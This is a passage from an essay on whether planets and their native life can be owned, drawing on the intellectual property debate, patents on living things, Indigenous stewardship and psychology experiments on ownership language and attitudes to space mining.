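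The accounts agree most closely about animals. Even *First Things*, which would let people exploit a planet of dinosaurs or mammals, says they would have "very serious duties" not to damage its animals and plants unduly. But if the company chose an island with no animals and could keep all the mine's effects there, the mine would violate no animal's rights, and Hadley and Cooke give animals no property in land they don't need. Someone who values the whole biosphere could still object, because the island's plants evolved separately from everything on Earth. Milan Ćirković argues that even if settlers kept native species alive in a few reserves, they would still have irreparably destroyed the wholeness of the habitat.

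### The Earth before anyone lived here

A planet where life might arise in a billion years has no inhabitants who could own it or suffer. To consider such planets, the planetary scientist Ian Crawford (2015) asks in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* at what point in the Earth's past, if any, it would have become wrong for an intelligent alien civilisation to colonise it. The colonists would probably have prevented human beings from evolving.

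The accounts give very different dates. Cockell values microbial communities, so his date would be when the first ones formed, at least three and a half billion years ago. Feinberg thinks rights require some awareness, so on his view the aliens could have lived among the microbes for roughly three billion years, until animals that could feel appeared, without violating anyone's rights. On Milburn's labour theory, the first property they had to respect would have belonged to some early animal that chose to build something. Rolston respects nature's potential to create, and might have asked them to stay away even before life began.

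Many people will feel that the aliens should have left the early Earth alone because humans would later evolve here, but it is difficult to turn this feeling into a moral claim. If the aliens had settled here four billion years ago, no human would ever have existed for them to wrong. If they had instead buried a poison that leaked out last year, there would be victims. Similarly, a trustee must not squander the inheritance of unborn grandchildren, but if no grandchildren are ever born, nobody has lost an inheritance.

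Directed panspermia is a proposal to deliberately send microbes to other planetary systems. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) recommends aiming at newborn planets, or systems still forming, to reduce the risk of interfering with native life. The purpose of seeding might then be acceptable on nearly every ethical view. But by that standard, the newborn Earth would have been an ideal target. Tavares and colleagues think planners should consider effects over geological time, including effects on life that has not yet begun, and on that view a planet's youth is a reason for caution.

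Conversely, Crawford also asks whether people have a duty to spread life to places that lack it, in case there is none anywhere else. Suppose that a hundred lifeless planets each have a one per cent chance of producing life on their own. If people seed them all successfully, a hundred planets will have life descended from Earth's. If people leave them alone, on average one planet will have life of its own, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none will. Someone who cares about the amount of life should seed them, while someone who cares about separate origins has a reason to wait. Both could accept seeding fifty and leaving fifty alone. Asking who owns the planets, or who has rights there, wouldn't help them choose, because no one is on any of them yet.

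## What does the dispute over "intellectual property" show?

Nobody has written a full property law for other planets, so it is hard to test whether calling a planet somebody's property would distort that law. Songs, inventions and brand names give better evidence, because people have argued for decades about whether to call them property. "Intellectual property" is the usual name for copyright, patents, trademarks and several smaller bodies of law. Film companies have campaigned to make people think of copying as theft, while programmers and law professors have objected to the word "property".

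### "You wouldn't steal a car"

In 2004 audiences began to see a short anti-piracy film before the main feature. Its captions listed things the viewer wouldn't steal (a car, a handbag, a television, a DVD) and ended with the claim that downloading pirated films is stealing. TorrentFreak's *New Investigation Unravels “You Wouldn’t Steal a Car” Anti-Piracy PSA* traces it to the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, which previewed it in Las Vegas that March. Warner Bros. produced it, and partners in Britain and Singapore helped distribute it. Its creative director, Ricky Mintz, thought it might play in cinemas for a week, but it ended up on a huge number of DVDs.

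The captions amount to a short argument: stealing is wrong, downloading a pirated film is stealing, so downloading one is wrong. The dispute is about the middle step, and the film gave no reason for it. A car thief leaves the owner without a car, but a studio whose film is downloaded still has the film, though it may have lost a sale. Green's *When Stealing Isn't Stealing* cites research suggesting that most people notice the difference.

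404 Media's *The Infamous ‘You Wouldn’t Steal a Car’ Anti-Piracy Font Was Pirated* later reported that the campaign had used a pirated clone of a typeface by the designer Just van Rossum, though TorrentFreak found evidence of this only in a PDF from the British campaign, not in the film. The example counts against the campaign's own comparison of piracy to theft, because van Rossum still had his typeface, though he may have lost a fee.

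The American Supreme Court drew the same distinction in 1985, when deciding whether bootleg Elvis Presley records counted as stolen goods. Copyhype's *Is Copyright Infringement Theft* (2010) quotes the ruling, which held that someone who infringes a copyright doesn't take physical control of it or wholly deprive its owner of its use, so infringement "does not easily equate with theft". The judges still treated copyright as a kind of property and denied only that every wrong against property is theft.

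Illegal downloading may still be wrong. If every reader took novels for free, few novelists could make a living. That is an argument about how to pay writers. The studios could have made a similar one about films, but they avoided it by calling downloading "stealing".

### Stallman's two objections

Richard Stallman, an American programmer, started the free software movement, which holds that people should be free to run, study, change and share the programs they use. In the year the film appeared, Stallman, in *Why the term ‘intellectual property’ is a seductive mirage*, urged readers to resist the term. He has kept revising the essay, and the current version is the GNU Project's *Did You Say “Intellectual Property”?*

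One objection to the term "intellectual property" is that it is biased, because it encourages people to think of copyright, patents and trademarks by analogy with rights over physical objects. Legislators who think this way then make these laws more like the law of physical property, which suits the companies that hold the rights.

Stallman thinks the deeper objection is that the term lumps together laws with different origins, rules and purposes. Copyright exists to promote authorship and covers the details of how a work expresses something. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing a useful idea. A trademark lets buyers know what they are buying. If Stallman opened a shop called "rms tea" (his initials) and sold the same teas as everyone else, the name would be a solid trademark even though there was nothing creative or innovative about it. So the claim that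 "intellectual property" promotes innovation is wrong about trademarks and largely wrong about copyright.

Stallman says experts make the same mistake. In 2006 a law professor praised the framers of the American constitution for their careful attitude to intellectual property, but the relevant clause covers only copyright and patents. He also rejects substitutes such as GOLEM, for "Government-Originated Legally Enforced Monopolies", because a new label might remove the bias, but people would still think the laws were one thing.

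Anyone can check the objection about lumping by reading the statutes. The objection about bias is that the word changed what lawmakers did, which requires evidence of cause and effect.

### How the word spread

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, counted uses of "intellectual property" in American federal court opinions for *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding* (Lemley 2004), which a law review published in 2005. He found 201 between 1943 and 1953, 555 between 1973 and 1983, and 3,863 between 1993 and 2003. He warns against making too much of the increase, partly because the number of cases also grew. He traces the modern sense of the term to the founding of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) in 1967, after which associations of patent lawyers renamed themselves to match. Practitioners also told him that they gained status at cocktail parties when they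 stopped calling themselves patent lawyers.

Over the same period, copyright came to last longer and cover more things, and penalties became harsher. But the change in language and the growth in rights could have a common cause. Studios with valuable old films had good reason to lobby for longer copyright, whether or not lawyers called it property.

Legal History Blog's *Hughes on the Origin of Intellectual Property* (2009) summarises research by the legal historian Justin Hughes, who found that nineteenth-century jurists often used "intellectual property" to mean copyright alone, and that officials at WIPO's predecessor helped to establish the broader sense. *Literary Property*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that people widely called copyright property in the late 1700s and early 1800s, and that calling it property is consistent with limiting it. The first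 US federal copyright statute, in 1790, gave authors at most 28 years, so the word "property" can't have been enough to make the rights long or absolute.

Another post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues, more modestly, that if Congress added a line to the Copyright Act saying that copyright is or isn't property, and changed nothing else, it would make no difference. People insist on the word, on this theory, because they want to influence how far the rights should go. This fits the evidence better than Stallman's version. A label matters most when a judge or legislator has to decide something the existing rules leave open, as they do with nearly everything on Mars.

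### Free riding

Lemley's main argument is about the economics that judges borrowed along with the word "property". The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1967 that private property makes people bear the harm their actions cause. If everyone may graze cattle on a common, each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only a share of the damage to the grass, so together they ruin the pasture. A sole owner bears all the damage and so has a reason to limit the herd.

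Lemley accepts this reasoning for land, because one person's use of a field gets in the way of another's. Ideas don't wear out, and copying them lets more people enjoy them, so an invention's effects on others are mostly benefits. Courts that reason about ideas as if they were land treat anyone who gains from an invention without paying as a "free rider" and try to stop the gain.

Even landowners can't charge for every benefit they create. Lemley gives the example of someone who plants flowers in a front garden and can't bill passers-by for enjoying them. He thinks creators need only enough protection to cover their costs, including a reasonable profit.

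Suppose a book takes $60,000 to write, counting a fair income for the author, and $4 a copy to print. It has 20,000 readers, each of whom would pay up to $15. With no copyright, rival printers push the price down to $4, and the author earns nothing. At $7 a copy, the author recovers exactly $60,000. But if the aim is to end free riding, the author should receive the whole value that readers get beyond the cost of printing, which is $220,000. Lemley sees no economic reason to give the author the extra $160,000. Stronger rights also raise prices and obstruct later authors who want to build on the book.

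Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, argued that a patent holder's right to exclude others is no different in principle from General Motors' right to keep Ford off its assembly line. Both rights do let their holders exclude others. But if Ford used the assembly line, General Motors couldn't build cars there at the same time, whereas if Ford copied an engine design, General Motors could go on using it. The reasons for the two rights are therefore different, and so are their sensible limits.

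Lemley considers other comparisons, such as to a government subsidy, and concludes that the law needs none of them. A shorter version of his article, also called *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*, ends by suggesting that people just say "IP" and, with luck, forget what the letters stood for.

### Kinsella's defence of an umbrella term

Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian patent lawyer who wants to abolish patents and copyright, replied to Stallman on his website, C4SIF. He agrees that "intellectual property" is biased and calls it a propaganda term for state monopolies. But he thinks people need to use words that others understand, just as they say "Department of Defense" without agreeing that it only defends. He asks what else he should have called his book *Against Intellectual Property*, since he opposes everything from patents to boat hull designs.

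He also thinks the laws do have something in common, because each lets one person control what others do with their own belongings. A patent holder can stop you from making a certain mousetrap out of your own materials, and Chanel can stop you from making a certain handbag even if your customer knows it is an imitation.

Whether it makes sense to group these laws depends on what one wants to say about them. Studying trademarks won't help someone decide how long a drug patent should last, but someone who opposes all the laws for the same reason needs a single term for them. Kinsella therefore gives a good answer to Stallman's claim that no general statement about intellectual property is worth making, though his reply doesn't justify careless generalizations.

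Kinsella also says that these laws amount to theft of real property. The studios accuse downloaders of stealing films, while he accuses copyright holders of stealing control over other people's paper, ink and hands. Both accusations presuppose an answer to the disputed question of who owns what.

### From songs to planets

The comparison between intellectual property and property claims in space goes back to at least 2004, when *silly property claims*, a two-sentence post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, grouped claims to the sun, Moon and planets with intellectual property as claims that had got out of control. The comparison works better on some points than on others.

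| Point of comparison | Songs and inventions | Planets | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral force without argument | "Stealing" makes copying sound wrong before anyone shows that it is theft | "Belongs to the Martians" makes settlement sound wrong before anyone shows that microbes can own land | Yes |
| One word for several questions | Copyright, patents and trademarks | Landing, mining, government and duties to native life | Yes |
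| Who gains from the word | Mostly companies that hold the rights | Would-be miners gain from "property rights"; Sagan gained nothing by giving Mars to its microbes | Partly |
| Using the thing up | A copy leaves the original in place | People can melt an ice deposit only once, and can't bring back a lineage they have killed | No |
| Seriousness of the wrong | "Theft" exaggerates the loss | "Theft" understates it if the settlers destroy life | No, it reverses |

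Lemley complains that judges apply the economics of land to things that aren't like land. That complaint doesn't apply to an ice field, because once one crew melts the ice, the next crew can't. A right to exclude others from the ice therefore has a justification that a right to exclude them from a song lacks.

Some of what people will want from Mars can be shared like a song. If a company spends $50 million surveying the planet for ice, a second company can use the survey without wearing it out. Lemley's test therefore applies, and the first company needs only enough protection to recover its costs. A law that granted "property in Martian resources" without distinguishing the survey from the ice would give one of them the wrong protection.

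*IP as Metaphor* compares intellectual property with illness. It argues that people create intellectual property but not illness, so a bad metaphor can lead them to grant rights that have no good justification. Martian microbes would resemble illness in this respect, since they would be what they are whatever people called them. But people would create any legal title to the ground around them, and the metaphors they used could affect what the owner was free to do to the microbes.

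### Patents on living things

Some patent disputes concern both intellectual property and the ownership of life. In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty filed a patent application, assigned to General Electric, that included claims on a bacterium. He had put four plasmids, pieces of DNA separate from the chromosome, into one bacterium so that it could break down several components of crude oil and might help clean up spills. The patent examiner allowed claims on the method of producing the bacteria and on a mixture of the bacteria with a carrier such as straw, but rejected the claims on the bacteria themselves.

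In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Chakrabarty could patent his bacterium. The majority held that patent law distinguishes between products of nature and human inventions, not between living and lifeless things. It contrasted the bacterium with a mixture of root bacteria for treating seeds, which the Court had refused to protect in 1948 because each species in it did only what it had always done. A new mineral found in the ground or a new plant found in the wild is also unpatentable, because such things are "free to all men and reserved exclusively to none".

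The Peoples Business Commission (1979), a campaign group that Jeremy Rifkin and Ted Howard directed, had asked the Court to refuse the patent. Its brief made three main objections:

1. Patents on plants had already led companies to replace thousands of traditional crops with a few uniform ones, which left farmers exposed to disease and put the world's seeds into a few companies' hands.
2. Genetic engineering as a whole was against the public interest, and patents would speed it up.
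3. No workable definition of life would stop patents from spreading from microbes to higher animals.

Crisis Magazine's *Patents Encroach upon the Body* quotes a further objection from Howard. He argued that to justify such patents, people must deny that life has any "vital" or sacred property, and so treat all living material as an arrangement of chemicals.

The evidence for the first objection is weaker than the brief suggests. The brief's most striking example is the blight that destroyed nearly 15 per cent of the American maize crop in 1970. The brief is right that uniform crops were the danger, but plant patents can't have caused the uniformity in this case. The Plant Patent Act of 1930 covered only plants that growers multiply without seed. The Plant Variety Protection Act became law at the end of 1970, too late to affect that year's crop, and it excluded first-generation hybrids, which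 most American farmers were planting.

The third objection was a good prediction. *Patenting Life* (Kevles, 2001) describes a congressional committee hearing on animal patents in 1987, and in 1988 the Patent Office granted Harvard University a patent on a mouse engineered to develop cancer. Congress did later set a limit, barring patents on human organisms in 2011. The judges in Chakrabarty's case left the hazards of genetic research to Congress and the executive. Genentech had urged them to do so in its *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* brief, and argued that if controversy could block a patent, the most revolutionary inventions would go unrewarded.

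Howard's argument about the sacred confuses patents with title to individual organisms. A patent lets its holder stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. It doesn't give the holder title to each bacterium, and it implies nothing about whether a bacterium is more than its chemistry. Farmers have owned cattle for thousands of years, often while thinking them sacred. Still, the phrase "owning life" covers both a farmer's title to a cow and a company's monopoly over a kind of cow, much as "intellectual property" covers both patents and trademarks. An objection to one kind of ownership may not apply to the other.

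The objectors also used the language of ownership. In their brief, they complained that private companies were manipulating food resources that "properly belong to the entire family of man", and they cited a call to recognise plants as the common heritage of all peoples. They answered a private claim with a collective one, as do people who say that humanity owns the Moon.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*. Myriad had located two human genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, in which certain mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It used its patents on the isolated DNA to stop other laboratories from testing for the mutations. The patients, doctors and researchers who sued argued that a company shouldn't control access to information about people's own bodies, that women couldn't get a second opinion before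 deciding on surgery, and that Myriad had found the genes rather than invented them. All nine justices agreed that separating a natural gene from its surroundings isn't invention, however valuable the discovery. They allowed patents on complementary DNA, which laboratories make by copying only the parts of a gene that code for a protein.

Campaigners often said that Myriad owned people's genes. This was an exaggeration, because it never had title to anyone's cells, but its monopoly harmed patients who wanted a second test. The complaint about access would have been just as strong if nobody had mentioned ownership.

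Under these two rulings, a company that found a microbe on Mars couldn't patent it or its genes in the United States, though it might be able to patent an Earth bacterium into which its scientists had put a Martian gene. Patent law is stricter here than the law of capture, which lets a hunter own a fox by catching it first. But the rule against patenting natural things protects only the public's freedom to use them. Any laboratory on Earth could grow a Martian microbe without a licence, and patent law wouldn't stop a crew on Mars from killing it.

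### Stewardship as a kind of property

Stallman and Lemley worry about too much property, but some people have suffered from having too little. At the televised 2004 Grammy Awards, the hip-hop duo OutKast performed a song that incorporated the "Beauty Way" song, which is sacred to the Navajo. *In Defense of Property* (Carpenter, Katyal and Riley, 2009) explains that American copyright law probably gave the Navajo no remedy, because it treats most Indigenous oral works as in the public domain, free for anyone to use. Tribal courts had no power over the performers either.

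Many scholars oppose giving Indigenous peoples property rights in their culture. Naomi Mezey fears that these peoples would exclude others and stop culture from flowing freely. Carpenter and colleagues reply that such critics picture property as one person's power to sell a thing and shut everyone else out. They see it instead as a bundle of limited rights that different people can hold over the same thing, some of them without owning it. On their stewardship model, a people may have a duty to care for a place, a song or an ancestor's remains, and the law should give them the rights they need to carry it out, such as access or a say in how others use it. They base this on "peoplehood", the idea that some things are so important to a group's identity that it could not survive as a people without them.

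Their main example is the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona. The mountain is sacred to the Navajo, and the Hopi believe that a holy presence, Ma'saw, directed them to care for the land. The mountain is on federal land, and the United States Forest Service allowed a ski resort there to make snow from treated sewage. Several tribes sued on grounds of religious freedom. They did not ask for the mountain back, and the resort could have kept running without the artificial snow. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against them, partly because the judges feared that such claims would in effect give tribes ownership of large areas of public land. In a dissent, Judge William Fletcher noted the "tragic irony" that the government had taken the land by force and now relied on owning it.

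Lemley had considered whether lawyers could keep using the word "property" by giving it a broad meaning. He doubted that they would keep the distinctions in mind, because most people take the word to mean things that persons own. The judges' reaction supports him, since the tribes asked for a limit on one use of the mountain and the majority treated this as a claim to the whole mountain.

Critics also ask who appoints the steward. Kal Raustiala and Stephen Munzer wonder whether Jewish people could make themselves stewards of klezmer, or African Americans of jazz. Munzer and Raustiala examined nine arguments for property in traditional knowledge and found that they justify at most a modest set of rights, according to an abstract in *Kristen Carpenter on Human Rights and Cultural Property* on the blog Turtle Talk. Carpenter, Katyal and Riley (2010), in *Clarifying Cultural Property*, answer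 that tribes don't appoint themselves at will. Their duties come from customary laws older than the United States, which set limits. The Navajo, for example, have four holy mountains and can't add a fifth. The rights American law gives tribes are already modest, often no more than a right to be consulted.

This answer works well for the Peaks but not for land on Mars, which no community has looked after. Someone would have to appoint the stewards, and that would again raise Raustiala and Munzer's question about competing claims.

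Carpenter and colleagues don't reject ownership, because they think some peoples can protect what matters to them only by holding title. They also think tribes will have to try to recover title if the government can always use its own to defeat a steward's claim. No government holds title on Mars. If states ever create titles there, they could write stewards' rights into them from the start, whereas the tribes in Arizona had to ask a court to limit an existing owner.

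## Does ownership language change people's judgments?

We can't tell from the Arizona mountain ruling alone whether the language of ownership misled the judges, because they may have had other reasons for their decision. Psychologists can isolate the effect of a word or a fact by giving two groups the same story with one detail changed and comparing the answers. They have done this with stories about robots, slaves, pets and crime, and one team has surveyed opinion on mining the Moon.

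### What people think somebody can own

Starmans and Friedman (2023), in *Why Children Believe They Are Owned*, summarise experiments they ran several years earlier with American adults. Participants read short stories in which somebody paid for or made a human, an alien, a robot or a human-like biological creation. In some versions the being was autonomous, meaning that it made its own decisions and people held it responsible for them. Participants were less likely to say that the buyer or maker owned an autonomous being, whichever kind it was. Sophisticated intelligence, a wide range of emotions and the ability to use language made no difference. Participants were also less likely to say that someone owned a human than that someone owned any of the other beings, so autonomy wasn't the only thing that mattered.

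The participants also judged whether it was morally acceptable to pay for the being and keep it, and autonomy had no effect on this judgment. They treated whether Smith owns the being and whether Smith may keep it as different questions.

In another story, a man sold himself, his child or a stranger. Most participants denied that the buyer owned the stranger but agreed that the buyer owned the man who had sold himself, and their answers about the child fell in between. Starmans (2023), in *Autonomy, the moral circle, and the limits of ownership*, explains such answers by proposing that people think autonomous beings own themselves and so can't be owned by anyone else. The psychologist Pascal Boyer instead thinks people's judgments depend on whether they include a being in their "moral circle", the set of beings they care about morally. Locke also started from self-ownership but, unlike most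 participants, denied that people could sell themselves into slavery.

Starmans and Friedman then asked 104 children aged four to seven and 101 adults whether anyone owned the animals and people in a set of pictures. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| Picture | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated animals (cat, dog, goldfish, hamster) | 96% | 88% |
| Wild animals (giraffe, owl, zebra, deer) | 9% | 34% |
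| Human children | 35% | 69% |
| Human adults | 11% | 48% |

In a second experiment, 62 children said 86 per cent of the time that parents own their children, but 28 per cent of the time that teachers own their pupils. In a third, 40 children heard about a boy and his mother. When the boy lived with his mother and she made his decisions, 89 per cent said she owned him, but when he lived alone and decided everything for himself, 52 per cent did. Parents who watched were surprised and often assured the experimenters that they hadn't taught their children this.

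The samples were small, and the children came mainly from one American city. The children were also judging whether somebody does own the animal, so they may simply have noticed that dogs have owners and giraffes usually don't. Julia Espinosa and Starmans had dealt with that problem in earlier experiments, described in Cognition Today's *Kids reason that Caged Animals are Owned but Free ones aren't*. They showed 94 children aged five to eight a person in a backyard with a wild animal, such as a deer or an owl, that was either caged or free. The children mostly thought the person owned the caged animal and not the free one. The answers of another 100 children followed the same pattern when they were shown a green alien with invented animals in an alien backyard, where they couldn't have known which animals are usually kept. For a third group of 81, the researchers replaced the cage with a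 tall fence, and children were much less likely to say that the alien owned an animal that could jump or fly over it.

These children reasoned rather like the judges in *Pierson v. Post*, who decided that catching the fox settled who owned it. None of these experiments tested judgments about microbes, though, and people may not think of cages and escape when a creature is too small to see.

Young children also have views about who can own things. According to Starmans and Friedman's review of other work, they think robots can but lifeless objects can't. Five- and six-year-olds also say that people no longer own their things while they are asleep, tied up or in a coma. These children connect owning with being able to act, as the theories of Milburn and Kianpour do. By this standard, the sleeper in the tent would own nothing, and a microbe probably couldn't own anything either.

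### Blaming the inventor

People may also say something belongs to somebody when they mean it is that person's fault. Stonehouse and Friedman tested this in 2026 with 2,499 participants, who judged whether created agents belonged to their inventors. Participants said yes more often when the agent had caused harm than when it had done good. This is surprising if "belongs" describes a set of rights, because people usually think harm is a reason to restrict an owner's rights. In the final experiment, participants' answers about belonging didn't closely match their answers about what rights anyone had over the agent.

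*The Double Standard of Ownership* reports related experiments on how people divide blame between owners and property that can act for itself. Participants never blamed the property more than its owner. But they always judged the two together, which may have prompted them to compare. People asked about the property alone might have blamed it more.

This meaning of "belongs" differs from all three readings of Sagan's sentence. Suppose a company releases engineered bacteria on Mars and they spread into a crater that scientists wanted to keep clean. People might well say that the bacteria belong to the company, meaning that it should pay for the damage. If a court took them literally, it might also give the company an owner's right to decide what happens to the bacteria, which few of those people would want.

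### Feeling like an owner

Some defenders of ownership expect owners to take better care of things. Marketing researchers have tested a version of this claim with people who feel that something is theirs but don't legally own it. They call this sense that something is "mine" or "ours", whatever the law says, "psychological ownership". In an early working paper, Shu and Peck (2021) reported two online studies, one laboratory study and two field studies that tried to strengthen the feeling with subtle prompts and then measured behaviour that preserves a common good.

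The journal article that followed, *Caring for the Commons* (Peck, Kirk and colleagues, 2021), contains four studies. Two were in a laboratory and two were outdoors, one with kayakers on a public lake and one with skiers at a state park, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *Walking Around Like They Own the Place*. *Exploring the Concept, Antecedents, and Consequences of Environmental Psychological Ownership* reports that kayakers picked up more rubbish from the lake after the researchers had strengthened their feeling of ownership, and that people who felt the park was theirs gave more money to protect it.

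The outdoor studies are good evidence for a modest claim because the researchers watched what people did instead of asking what they would do. But picking up a floating bottle takes a kayaker little effort, and nobody on the lake wanted the bottle to stay there. A settler who wants to melt ice that contains microbes faces a real conflict, and feeling like an owner could make the settler more or less willing to melt it.

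There is some evidence that it does, and that it can encourage both care and control. *The Two Routes of Collective Psychological Ownership* distinguishes two beliefs that come with the feeling that a place is "ours". The belief that we are responsible for the place goes with an intention to look after it, while the belief that we have the right to decide about it goes with an intention to keep outsiders away. *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, a study of how people in China make environmental decisions, similarly warns that a possessive feeling of individual ownership can make people domineering and lead them to exploit nature. It predicts that feelings of ownership will do more good when people think of nature as belonging to everyone, particularly in collectivist cultures.

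So a campaign that taught people to think of Mars as humanity's planet might lead many visitors to treat it carefully. It might also make them feel entitled to decide what happens to Mars, which is the attitude Sagan wanted to prevent. A campaign promoting the first settlers' ownership could have a worse effect, because they might look after their crater well but turn away later arrivals.

All of this research concerns the feeling that something is mine or ours, whereas Sagan said that Mars belonged to somebody else. Starmans and Friedman cite research in which children aged four to seven judged that touching another person's property was worse than looking at it, and that whether touching was acceptable depended on the owner's consent. Telling people that microbes own Mars might therefore make them hesitate to touch it. It might also make them look for somebody who can give permission, which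 only a human guardian could do.

### One word in a report on crime

Stallman's charge of bias assumes that a comparison can steer people's thinking. The best-known experiments that test this are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the imaginary city of Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the others read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

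The researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Enforcement made up 74 per cent of the answers from students who read about a beast and 56 per cent from those who read about a virus. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor, and nearly everyone else named the statistics.

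Later experiments in the series narrowed down the explanation:

- Changing only one word, so that crime was "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city, still produced a gap of 71 to 54 per cent among 253 people.
- Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a report without the metaphor produced no gap (64 and 65 per cent), so merely having the word in mind wasn't enough.
- Moving the metaphor from the first sentence to the last removed its effect on which information people wanted to look up, which suggests that it works by shaping how they read what follows.

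Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that a metaphor made a larger difference than the one between Democrats and Republicans. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they again found an effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of offering their own ideas.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so a difference between people who read the beast version and people who read the virus version couldn't show which group the metaphor had influenced. They added a third version that called crime "a problem", and removed other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". They ran one experiment in Dutch and three in English. The first three each had about 250 participants and could easily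 have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Calling crime a beast, a virus or a problem made no difference in any of the four.

People in the first two experiments did favour enforcement more after reading the report than before, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime may itself have this effect. But the question before the report was about the country's ten largest cities, and the question after it was about one city where crime was rising, so the change in question may explain the higher averages.

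Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. One of the five policies was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. In 2011, 35 people rated how far each policy was about enforcement, from 0 to 100, and this one averaged 59. When 242 people rated it in 2014, the average was 37, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as reform. They then reanalysed the large experiment by Steen and colleagues together with a new one of their own. With the policy reclassified, 34 per cent of beast readers and 30 per cent of virus readers chose enforcement.

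That result warrants caution because it depended on how a single policy was classified. Under the old classification, virus readers had seemed more inclined to enforcement than beast readers, the opposite of the prediction. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran an experiment that left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between police patrols and educational reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of beast readers and 53.4 per cent of virus readers, and by 70.7 per cent of Republicans and 48.8 per cent of Democrats. The gap between the metaphors was about a third as large as the gap between the parties, far less than was claimed in 2011.

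In between, Christmann and Göhring published *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (2016), for which they gave a translated report to 115 students and recent graduates. About a quarter of them proposed reform and enforcement equally. Without those answers, readers of the beast version proposed enforcement more often, but the difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction from the one predicted and is easier to pass. With those answers included, the difference wasn't significant. Christmann and Göhring call this a successful replication, which seems generous.

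The metaphor probably has a small effect, perhaps 5 to 8 percentage points, that easily disappears when researchers change the method. This gives Stallman some support. People who couldn't remember which word they had read were influenced as much as people who could, so lawmakers who sincerely deny that "property" affects them might be wrong. The metaphor also worked best when it came before the details, as the name of a body of law does.

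However, the participants read one paragraph about an imaginary city and answered within minutes, while a legislator who votes on copyright hears from lobbyists, colleagues and voters over months. Those months could erase a small effect or, through repetition, make it large, and these experiments can't show which. The experiments also didn't compare "property" with another word. A suitable comparison word would be difficult to find, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that even "problem" was not only more literal than "beast" but also made crime sound less severe.

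The effect of the studios' film, which called downloading stealing, is harder to assess than that of a paragraph about Addison. Its makers wanted as many people as possible to see it, so there were few similar people who hadn't seen it to compare with viewers. Those who saw it in a cinema had usually just paid for a ticket, so they weren't typical of people who download films. A later fall in copying might have been due to the film, lawsuits or better legal services, while faster internet connections might have increased copying and hidden a real effect.

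### Who may mine the Moon?

In *Protecting the Planet or Destroying the Universe?*, Hornsey, Fielding and colleagues (2022) asked people in 27 countries about mining four places that companies can't yet mine profitably. Participants imagined a future in which the gains outweighed the costs, and 4,819 of them passed all the attention checks. In a second study, 559 Americans each read about one proposal, to mine the Moon, asteroids or the frozen tundra of Alaska or Siberia. The table gives average approval on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is the midpoint.

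| Place | 27 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 4.36 | 5.19 |
| The Moon | 3.88 | 3.95 |
| Ocean floor | 3.44 | not asked |
| Antarctica | 3.22 | not asked |
| Tundra | not asked | 4.43 |

In 21 of the 27 countries, people approved of both kinds of space mining significantly more than of either kind on Earth. Japan was an exception, since people there preferred mining the ocean floor to mining asteroids.

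The approval score combined questions about whether people would encourage or ban the mining with questions about the company's moral position, such as whether it was "entitled" to mine there or had "no right" to. Hornsey and colleagues merged the two sets because the answers correlated very strongly (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match). People who thought a company had no right to mine the Moon usually wanted to stop it too. The survey can't show whether people oppose mining because they think the company has no right to do it, or say it has no right because they dislike the idea.

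Americans approved of mining the tundra more than mining the Moon, even though the researchers told everyone in that study that no people lived at the site and that it had no sensitive plants or animals. This is true of the Moon but doubtful for the tundra, as Hornsey and colleagues admit. If the Americans believed what they read, concern for living things can't explain the difference. They may have thought that the Moon belongs to everyone or is beautiful, or they may have been used to seeing it every night. The researchers didn't ask them why.

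Asteroids are as lifeless as the Moon, but people objected much less to mining them. Americans who saw nature as fragile were less willing to mine the Moon (a correlation of −0.32), but their view of nature barely predicted their opinion of asteroid mining (−0.11). This poses some difficulty for theories that treat all lifeless worlds alike, such as Feinberg's. Rolston's view that we should respect places that seem to deserve a name of their own would predict the difference. But people who cared most about moral purity were somewhat more opposed than others to mining asteroids, so dislike of disturbing the heavens may also play a part.

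Whether the mining company was American or Russian had no reliable effect on these Americans' answers. If they had thought of the Moon as territory that a country might take, they would probably have minded a Russian mine more. Hornsey and colleagues warn that this could change if space mining became a matter of national pride. The answers may be out of date, since the university approved the research in 2015, long before the president proclaimed an aspiration to settle the solar system. They were also first reactions from online volunteers who knew little about the subject. People had longer to talk in the Royal Society's *Public Dialogue on Space* (2023), which the polling company Ipsos ran. They often thought lasting projects such as solar power from space were easier to justify than mining, which they saw as a temporary fix.

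### From what people judge to what is right

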